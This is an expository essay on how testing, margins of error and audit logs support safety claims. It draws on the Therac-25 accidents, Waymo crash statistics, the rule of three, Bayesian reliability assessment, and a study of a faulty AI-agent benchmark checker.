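# Margins of Error, Test Coverage and Audit Logs in Safety-Critical AI

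## What is claimed before and after an incident

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include radiotherapy machines, aircraft controls and driverless vehicles, many of which now rely on software for protection that mechanical devices used to provide. Nobody can prove such software safe by testing every input. Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that any nontrivial program accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and that an input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit out of thousands. Developers therefore test a sample of inputs and infer from it how the software will handle the rest.

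People outside the company depend on two statements about the system. Before deployment, the developer claims that the system's failure rate is below some figure *p* under stated conditions. After an incident, the organisation running the system gives a post-incident account of what happened, why it happened, what the organisation knew beforehand and what it has disclosed. Margins of error and test coverage (the share of items on a stated list that the tests have exercised) are relevant to the developer's claim. The post-incident account requires an audit log, which is a time-ordered record of events kept so that someone other than its owner can check what happened.

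### The developer's claim

In this invented example, a driverless shuttle carries patients and staff between hospital buildings and must stop for people in its path. Each such encounter is one *demand*, an occasion on which the system must act correctly to keep people safe. A failure means not stopping in time. In testing, the shuttle has gone through 30,000 encounters without a failure.

The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per demand. Demands are hard to count on open roads, so companies often count failures per mile or per hour instead.

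A rate means little without the conditions it applies to. For vehicles, these conditions are called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes the usual definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is designed, including restrictions of place, weather and time of day. ASAM, a standards body, gives an example similar to the shuttle, a low-speed pod whose ODD may include urban areas with predefined routes, pedestrians and cyclists. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. If the developer cannot show enough safety within the conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further. That is sensible engineering, but it also lets a developer improve a claimed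 rate by shrinking the ODD, so the rate and the ODD must be reported together.

Inside the ODD some demands are common and others rare. The *operational profile* states how often each kind occurs in real use. If demands of kind *i* make up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the total, and the system fails on a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of them, the overall rate is

*p* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *p<sub>i</sub>*.

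Suppose 95% of the shuttle's encounters are with people on foot, and it fails in 1 of every 100,000 of these. The other 5% are with wheelchair users, and it fails in 1 of every 1,000. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 17,000, and more than four fifths of the failures involve wheelchair users.

Musa and Ackerman give an example of a complete claim. A tester might state, with a given level of confidence, that the software has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure, in an environment with specified inputs and input frequencies. If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability of surviving a time *t* is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, so this amounts to at most about one failure in 200,000 hours. Their method requires the tester to define failure, specify an operational profile and set a target failure rate before measuring.

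The confidence level applies to the *margin of error*, the range within which the true value plausibly lies, given the evidence. This is easy to confuse with a *safety margin*, which is spare capacity in the system itself. If a shuttle brakes early enough to stop two metres short of a person when half a metre would do, the extra metre and a half is a safety margin. Testing the shuttle another 30,000 times may narrow the margin of error around its failure rate, but it doesn't change the braking distance or the danger to the person in front.

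Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. The figure covers more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo also gives margins of error for its crash rates, as 95% confidence intervals. Analysts cautioned about an earlier release of the figures that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Claims about other roads would need separate evidence.

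### The operator's account

The *operator* is the organisation that runs the deployed system and answers for it after an incident. It may also be the developer, as Waymo is. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, defines the operator in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as the entity operating a vehicle with an automated driving system on a public road, and notes that the operator may also be a manufacturer.

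The order legally requires companies to provide part of the post-incident account. It covers crashes in which the automated system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report such a crash within five calendar days of learning of it if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag deploys or a vehicle is towed away. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

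Requiring companies to be truthful doesn't give outsiders a way to check their claims. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the crash narrative. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this allows potentially critical details to be redacted. The objection seems right, because these fields connect a crash to the developer's earlier claim. Without the ODD status, for instance, a reader cannot tell whether the crash counts against the claimed failure rate.

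The timing of evidence matters for both statements. A developer who defines failure after a collision can decide that a late stop that only brushed a pedestrian was not a failure, or that drizzle had put the shuttle outside its ODD. The definition, the ODD and the full list of tests constrain the developer only if someone can show what they were before the collision. The operator's account depends partly on what the shuttle's sensors registered in the second before impact, which is lost unless the system recorded it. What the operator knew beforehand can be checked only against letters, complaints and test reports that were dated when they were written.

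After an incident, engineers can rerun the software and interview witnesses, and sometimes they find the fault that way. But a rerun shows what the system can do, and engineers need a record from the day to establish that it did so then. Recent accounts by Cruise, Tesla and OpenAI raise this difficulty, but the best-documented early case is forty years old.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson and Turner pieced it together from lawsuits,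 correspondence and regulators' files, and warn that they could not guarantee these documents were correct.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, a turntable had to move a target and filter into place before the machine fired a beam into them with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. For electrons, magnets on the same turntable spread the weaker beam. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this, but AECL left much of that protection to software in the Therac-25.

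AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 was a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes and gives a probability for each. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, without justifying either number. AECL's quality assurance manager later told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours "of use".

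The first overdose happened in June 1985 at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. He later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical treatment dose of about 200. The centre had the machine's printout feature switched off, so there was no paper record of the treatment.

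AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that nobody had reported the incident to the company before it received the patient's lawsuit in March 1986. Leveson and Turner note that the suit was dated 13 November 1985 and that Still recalled AECL receiving official notice that month. They conclude that some AECL administrators must have known earlier. The dated court filing made it possible to check AECL's account of what it knew, but there was no comparable record of what the machine had done.

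At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the console repeatedly showed "no dose" while the patient received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, by an AECL technician's later estimate. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a faulty microswitch, one of three that sensed the turntable's position, and changed the design so that one faulty switch could no longer cause the computer to misread that position. It then told hospitals that the modification had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its final report to the FDA on the same accident, AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

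Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from combining the failure probability of a microswitch with those of the other interlocks. Even if the calculation was sound, it covered only overdoses caused by a switch. If, for example, switches had caused nine overdoses in ten and software the tenth, making switch failures 100,000 times rarer would have cut the total risk only tenfold. If software had caused them all, changing the switches would not have reduced the risk. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose.

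Hospitals still relied on the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. When the hospital enquired, AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have been responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. Its reply came seven months after the Hamilton accident. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given the improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The hospital could not check whether slotted trays had caused the stripes, because it had thrown the trays out before anyone recognised the burn as abnormal.

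The cause came to light in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the treatment. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine, could not reproduce the message and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also told him that AECL knew of no earlier overexposures. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none.

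Three weeks later the same technician made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with her, since she remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the malfunction depended on how fast she made the edit. After some practice, Hager could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce it, and Hager explained how quickly he had to type. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

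The fault was a race between parts of the program running at the same time. One part set the beam according to the mode first entered and did not read the entry again after moving on, while another positioned the turntable according to the corrected entry. A quick correction could therefore leave an X-ray beam with the turntable set for electrons, and the software appears to have had no check for this mismatch. Edward Miller of the FDA observed that these machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on such exact timing.

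Hager's experiment refuted the claim that an overdose was impossible. It could not show what dose each patient had received, because the dose varied enormously when different clinics simulated the fault. It also did not explain every accident, since the FDA attributed a second Yakima patient's overdose in January 1987 to a different software defect.

At a meeting that March, users asked AECL for a printed audit trail to help diagnose faults. The quality assurance manager replied that the machine's memory was too small. He also said that AECL had tested its latest changes but had not documented the tests, and that two outside experts had reviewed the software, though he could not name them. Leveson and Turner explain that when a machine of this kind misbehaves, the sensor may have reported wrongly, the software may have issued a wrong command, or the actuator may have briefly failed on its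 own. Nobody can tell which without a thorough investigation and records of the software's internal state. An engineer who suspects the hardware can always blame a passing fault, as AECL did at Hamilton. Leveson and Turner therefore recommend designing audit trails into software from the beginning.

### Are failure probabilities worth stating?

Revisiting the case after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that audit trails had become common and the difficulty was now making sense of the data they collect. She remained critical of numerical risk claims. She reports that for every accident involving software that she had investigated or read about in those years, a probabilistic risk assessment had persuaded decision makers that the accident could not happen. She argues that a specific software flaw has no meaningful probability, since anyone who knew enough about it to calculate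 one could fix it.

Accident reports are a skewed sample because they leave out the systems whose assessments held up. Her argument about flaws is harder to answer. Musa and Ackerman would reply that chance comes from how the software is used. The Tyler fault was always in the program, and how often it hurt someone depended on how often a technician corrected the mode quickly. This reply works if the operational profile is known. AECL's analysts didn't know how often technicians made fast corrections and had no reason to find out.

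Leveson's preferred model is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify and so excludes probabilities about the future. She reports that the Navy has lost no SUBSAFE submarine since the programme began after a sinking in 1963, whereas it had previously lost one every three years on average. One programme's record cannot show how much of that improvement is due to the ban on probabilities. The rule does separate past results from predictions, which safety claims often confuse. An outsider with the test records can verify that the shuttle stopped in time in 30,000 test encounters. The claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands is an inference, which needs a statistical argument and some assumptions about how the tests resemble the hospital.

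## Sampling error: what a number of tests can show about a failure rate

The statistical method is to assume that the shuttle is worse than its developer claims and calculate how likely its test record would then be. If the shuttle fails with probability *p* on each encounter, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A shuttle that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters would have practically no chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 would have about a three in four chance. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000.

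### The rule of three

Testers usually draw the line at the failure rate for which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 30,000 encounters without a failure, the bound is 1 in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 1 in 6,500.

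*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what the 95% means in classical statistics. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this long with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. This is easily mistaken for a 95% probability that the shuttle meets the bound, but that probability would also depend on how likely the shuttle was to meet it before any testing.

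The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. The shuttle with the mixed operational profile described earlier, which failed on 1 in 17,000 encounters overall, would complete 30,000 encounters without a failure about one time in six. Only 1,500 of those encounters would involve wheelchair users, so a run without failures supports a bound of only 1 in 500 for them.

By this measure, the Therac-25's record looks like weak evidence of safety. The 500 patients treated in Tyler without a serious accident were compatible with a serious overdose in about 1 of every 170 patients. If AECL's 2,700 hours "of use" had all been free of failures, they would have supported an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 900 hours. AECL's fault tree, by contrast, gave probabilities of a few in a billion or less.

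### When some of the tests fail

If the shuttle fails once in 30,000 encounters, the best single estimate of its failure rate is 1 in 30,000, but the margin of error is wide. The standard exact interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For *k* failures in *n* tests, its upper end is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of *k* or fewer failures, and its lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of *k* or more.

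A common shortcut assumes that the estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true rate. The interval is then *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* = *k*/*n*. The table compares the two intervals, with both ends given as failures per 30,000 encounters.

| Failures seen | Normal approximation | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
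| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 20.2 to 42.8 |

With no failures the shortcut gives a margin of error of zero, as if the tests had proved the shuttle perfect. With one or three it includes negative failure rates and sets the upper end too low, which is the dangerous direction. The trouble is that a small count cannot fall below zero but can easily come out higher, so its distribution is lopsided. Thirty thousand tests are still a small sample in this respect, because what matters is the number of failures. (The exact upper end for zero failures is 3.7 rather than 3 because a two-sided interval keeps 2.5% for each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper end.)

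For tests of language models, Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended standard errors based on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues objected in 2025 that these are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

A safety claim depends on the upper bound on the failure rate. One failure raises the one-sided 95% bound from 3/*n* to 4.74/*n*, and two raise it to 6.30/*n*. After a single failure, the shuttle's developer would need about 47,400 encounters in total to return to a bound of 1 in 10,000, assuming the software stays the same. If engineers fix the fault, the earlier encounters tested a different version of the software, and they count only to the extent that someone can argue the fix changed nothing else.

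### Tests that resemble one another

The rule of three applies only if the tests are independent, and the shuttle's may not be. Suppose its 30,000 encounters consist of 600 scenes with 50 variants each, where the variants of a scene share the same doorway and pedestrian but differ slightly in speed and lighting. A shuttle that handles one variant will probably handle the next, so later variants add less information.

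Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For groups of *m* tests with correlation *ρ* between the outcomes in a group, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 30,000 encounters are equivalent to about 2,800 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

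| Correlation within a scene | Effective sample | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,700 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.2 | 2,800 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 600 | 1 in 200 |

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models successive runs of a program with a correlation of (*λ* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *λ* is the probability that a run fails given that the previous one failed. When failures are rare, *p* is small and the correlation is almost exactly *λ*. So if the correlation between variants of a scene is 0.2 and one variant fails, any other variant of that scene has about a 20% chance of failing too.

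These bounds are approximate, because the design effect describes how correlation inflates the variance of an average, and using the effective sample size in the rule of three is a convenient extension of that idea. One way to check them is to suppose that a few scenes contain a fault that makes a fifth of their variants fail, while the rest never fail. Fifty variants would almost certainly expose a faulty scene, so 600 clean scenes limit faulty scenes to about 1 in 200, and failures to about 1 in 1,000 encounters, close to the figure in the table. If failure rates vary more smoothly from scene to scene, a correlation of 0.2 can give a bound nearer 1 in 2,200. The developer can't tell from a clean record which pattern is right, or what the correlation is, because every test had the same outcome. The developer has to estimate *ρ* from earlier versions that did fail, or assume a value.

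A developer can use the formula to decide whether to add variants or scenes. Doubling the variants to 100 per scene would double the number of tests but raise the effective sample only from about 2,800 to 2,900. Doubling the scenes instead would raise it to about 5,600.

Failures can also cluster in open-road driving, even though it isn't divided into scenes. Salako and Zhao list several reasons. Inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a vehicle that meets one soon meets others. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. Conditions can also worsen steadily, as when an aircraft flies into turbulent weather.

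### The infeasibility argument

A shuttle developer with a few months and enough scenes can establish a bound of 1 in 10,000. The target for road deaths is far lower, and a long-standing argument holds that no developer can establish it by testing alone. The best-known early statements of this argument are two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the reasoning to driverless cars in a study that Zhao and colleagues use as their point of comparison.

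In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The public has reason to demand that driverless cars at least match that rate, and Zhao and colleagues cite proposals for cars a hundred or a thousand times safer.

By the rule of three, a developer whose only evidence is miles driven without a failure needs 3/*p* of them to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate per mile is below *p*. For the fatality rate of human drivers, that is 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour twelve and a half years. Showing that a car is a hundred times safer would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

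Testing is also easier to interpret when nobody dies. If people do die, the developer has to distinguish one low fatality rate from another. RAND calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatal crashes and the fleet about 43, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

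All of this assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software and deploying it in new places. Strictly speaking, the test count should restart after each change. Zhao and colleagues partly defend the assumption by arguing that the whole car's failure rate might stay about the same through updates if a simple, unchanging safety system catches nearly all the learning software's errors. They call this a first approximation, since new software may make errors that the safety system was not designed to catch.

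The last premise is that the evidence must exist before the car goes into service. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost as far as the RAND figure, but the public bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. Regulators can limit that risk by letting a fleet grow in stages, but in doing so they concede that testing beforehand cannot supply all the evidence.

Because deaths are rare, researchers can study more common events instead. Developers testing in California had to report *disengagements*, occasions when control passed from the car to a human driver. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted eight models of software improvement to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. They estimated that the car would typically go 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts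 useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety decisions. A model fitted to past versions cannot show that the latest update has made things worse until the car fails again. Disengagements can also become rarer because drivers trust the car more and no longer step in when they should.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The most developed reply accepts the arithmetic but argues that evidence other than test miles should count too, since developers usually know something about a system before testing begins. In *Bayesian* inference, an assessor expresses that knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. However, a complete prior contains more detail than anyone can justify, and when tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified details can determine the conclusion.

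Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor names an engineering goal *ε*, a failure rate well below the one to be claimed, and a probability *θ* that the car already meets it. The evidence for *θ* may include:

- formal verification of a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a stop without relying on machine learning
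- the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, including how many later turned out to have faults
- failure-free operation in simulation, so far as the simulation is realistic.

The assessor also sets a lower bound on the failure rate, because tyres and engines sometimes fail whatever the software does. Infinitely many priors fit these few statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

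When no test has failed, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts the whole probability *θ* exactly at the goal *ε*, giving no credit for doing better. The remaining doubt goes just above the claimed bound *p*, where the car is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. Clean tests then shift the odds between these two possibilities:

odds after testing ≈ *θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e<sup>*n*(*p* − *ε*)</sup>.

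Suppose the shuttle's engineers aimed for 1 failure in 100,000 encounters, an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, and the claim is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor's odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the tests have to multiply them by 2.1. That takes about 8,300 independent clean encounters, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the assessor starts at 10% confidence, the tests must multiply the odds by 171, which takes about 57,000 encounters.

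To test the claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of making it a hundred times safer than one. The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car meets this goal, and rises to 476 million with 10%. Less demanding claims need far fewer miles. If the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 miles and prior confidence is again 90%, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 miles.

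The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost the same as the RAND figure, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The method therefore reduces the driving needed only if the developer already has good reason to think it more likely than not that the car is a hundred times safer than a person. Zhao and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the dependability now wanted of driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem", and this seems to me the main limit on the method. The method does require the assessor to write down a single probability and the reasons for it, which an outsider can then dispute.

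Even then, no amount of driving without a death will support a claim stricter than the goal *ε*, because the assessor stated no view about rates below it. By the formula in the 2020 paper, one death would raise the distance needed for the human-level claim from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. This is because the worst-case prior then moves the assessor's 90% from the goal down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. Raising the floor to one in 10<sup>12</sup> would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles. The floor is a guess about tyres and engines, and although it made no difference while the record was clean, after a death it changes the requirement by hundreds of millions of miles.

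New software and new cities raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty the company needs another 19 million clean miles there, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied to that city, while for the second the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse.

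Salako and Zhao show that when the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent, additional clean tests eventually reduce the assessor's confidence. A long clean record may mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests were so alike, or so easy, that passing one meant passing them all. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands would eventually fail if the tests were independent, but tests that merely repeat the first can keep succeeding forever. Past a certain point, more clean tests therefore favour the second explanation. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none, because they are evidence that the outcomes vary.

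The effect is milder for software simple enough to have no faults, such as some nuclear protection systems. If an assessor is 70% confident that the software is perfect and allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, confidence levels off at about 93% instead of falling, but never reaches 95%. This milder case does not apply to cars that depend on machine learning.

### What robotaxi mileage supports

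When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many crashes Waymo's fleet has had. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argues that direct comparison is limited because Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles while Americans drive three trillion miles each year, but the size of the human total hardly affects the margin of error.

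Waymo's cars have been in enough injury crashes to allow a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo's published figures imply about 183 crashes causing any injury, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

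The 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The exact interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction lies between roughly 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement. With so few crashes, though, classifying two more as serious would lower the estimated reduction to 91%. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which crashes were serious and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time.

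Results for single cities need more care. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so a count of zero there is strong evidence. Waymo reported in June that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 over the 5.4 million miles driven in Atlanta, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time.

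*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides some independent support for the injury figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement about which ones a reasonable person would have reported. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

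The choice of human benchmark is more open to dispute than the arithmetic. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, matched the benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Critics cited by Infobae object that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly reflect the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That study answers the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers.

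None of this mileage yet supports a separate claim about deaths. At the national rate used in the RAND study, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet on city streets, and Waymo advises against using it. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities, and it does not report them as a separate category. It instead cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Human drivers had caused all of those crashes, so the simulation cannot reveal fatal crashes that only the software would cause.

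Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for useful comparisons, and that it uses other methods to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release. The mileage is good evidence about the injuries the fleet has caused so far. To apply it to the next version, an assessor must judge how likely it is that the change has made nothing worse, as with a move to a new city. Without confidence in that, a new version would need to drive for about 16 months without a death, at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week, to support the claim that it is no more deadly than a human driver.

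## Errors that more testing does not reduce

The rule of three and the exact interval measure *sampling error*, which arises because the shuttle's developer can test only some of the encounters it will meet. Sampling error shrinks as the number of tests grows. *Systematic error* pushes every result in the same direction, so further tests only repeat it. If each result carries a bias *β*, and the results otherwise vary independently with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of an average over *n* tests is

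*β*² + *σ*²/*n*.

A confidence interval calculated from test results reflects sampling error but not bias. With enough tests, a developer can report a very narrow margin of error around the wrong figure. The bias may come from a checker that misses failures, a simulator that differs from the real world, software that has changed since the test, or records too coarse to distinguish types of failure.

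### Checkers that miss failures

Someone or something has to decide whether the shuttle succeeded in each of its 30,000 test encounters. It might be an engineer watching video or a program reading sensor data, and software testers call it the test *oracle*. If this checker catches a fraction *c* of failures, it reports failures at the rate *cp*. A clean record limits *cp* to about 3/*n*, so the upper bound on the true failure rate is

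*p* ≈ 3/(*cn*).

With a perfect checker, the upper bound on the shuttle's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the checker catches 80% of failures, the bound rises to 1.25 in 10,000, and if it catches 10%, to 10 in 10,000. Testing more encounters lowers all three bounds but leaves the ratios between them unchanged, and a record with no detected failures doesn't show which bound is right.

A checker may also miss one kind of failure entirely. In the example of the shuttle whose failures mostly involve wheelchair users, a checker that measures how close the shuttle came to a person's torso would miss a collision with a footrest. It could catch every failure involving people on foot and still catch only 16% of all failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about security testing, where the statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of fault that the checker can detect.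 For example, a tool that detects memory errors may not flag a test input that gives an attacker administrator privileges.

Not knowing the miss rate is worse than knowing that it is high. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that missed failures need not prevent testers from reaching the very low bounds that critical systems require, but can limit how much confidence in those bounds is justified. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the shuttle is unsafe and, independently, a 20% chance that the checker cannot detect the way it fails. A long clean record rules out an unsafe shuttle only if the checker works, so the assessor's doubt falls from 10% to about 2% and stays there.

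### Measuring the miss rate with planted failures

The developer can estimate *c* by planting failures. Engineers might stage 100 failures on a closed track by delaying the brakes so that the shuttle strikes a dummy. They would then mix the recordings with ordinary ones and count how many of the staged failures the checker reports. If it reports 80, the estimate of *c* is 80%, with an exact interval from 71% to 87%. A cautious developer would use the low end. Together with a 97.5% limit for the clean record, this gives a bound of 1.7 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. More encounters would not narrow the margin around *c*, which depends on the number of planted failures.

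The planted failures must also resemble real ones. If all the dummies stand upright, the checker that overlooks footrests will score 100%.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied the method to the checkers themselves, mainly the one in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers by changing records in a database. Chen wrote eight audits of the checker and then planted defects in it to see whether the audits detected them. Some audits test whether the checker leaves the database unchanged. Others give it cases with known answers, such as an agent that did nothing, which must fail. The audits detected 54 of the 57 planted defects that changed the checker's behaviour. The three misses were the same defect in three settings. It made the checker suppress an internal error, and the audit designed to catch this then recorded the case as "not applicable".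 Since Chen devised all the defects, the result does not show how often the audits would detect defects that nobody has thought of.

The audits also exposed a defect that had turned failures into successes in 1,244 of Chen's 4,320 earlier test runs. To decide whether an agent had completed its task, the benchmark's checker reset the database, carried out the correct solution and left the result in place. The benchmark's own software did not read the database again, so its scores were unaffected. Chen's software scored each run after the session had ended, so it read the result of the correct solution instead of the agent's work, and even an agent that had changed nothing passed the database check.

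Chen's recorded success rate was 94.3%, but the corrected rate was 65.5%. This error of 28.8 percentage points was far larger than the recorded rate's sampling margin, which is ±0.7 points if the runs are treated as independent. Comparing agents did not cancel the error, because its size varied between them. The correction lowered one agent's rate by 24 points and another's by 34, and the apparent leader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, dropped to third.

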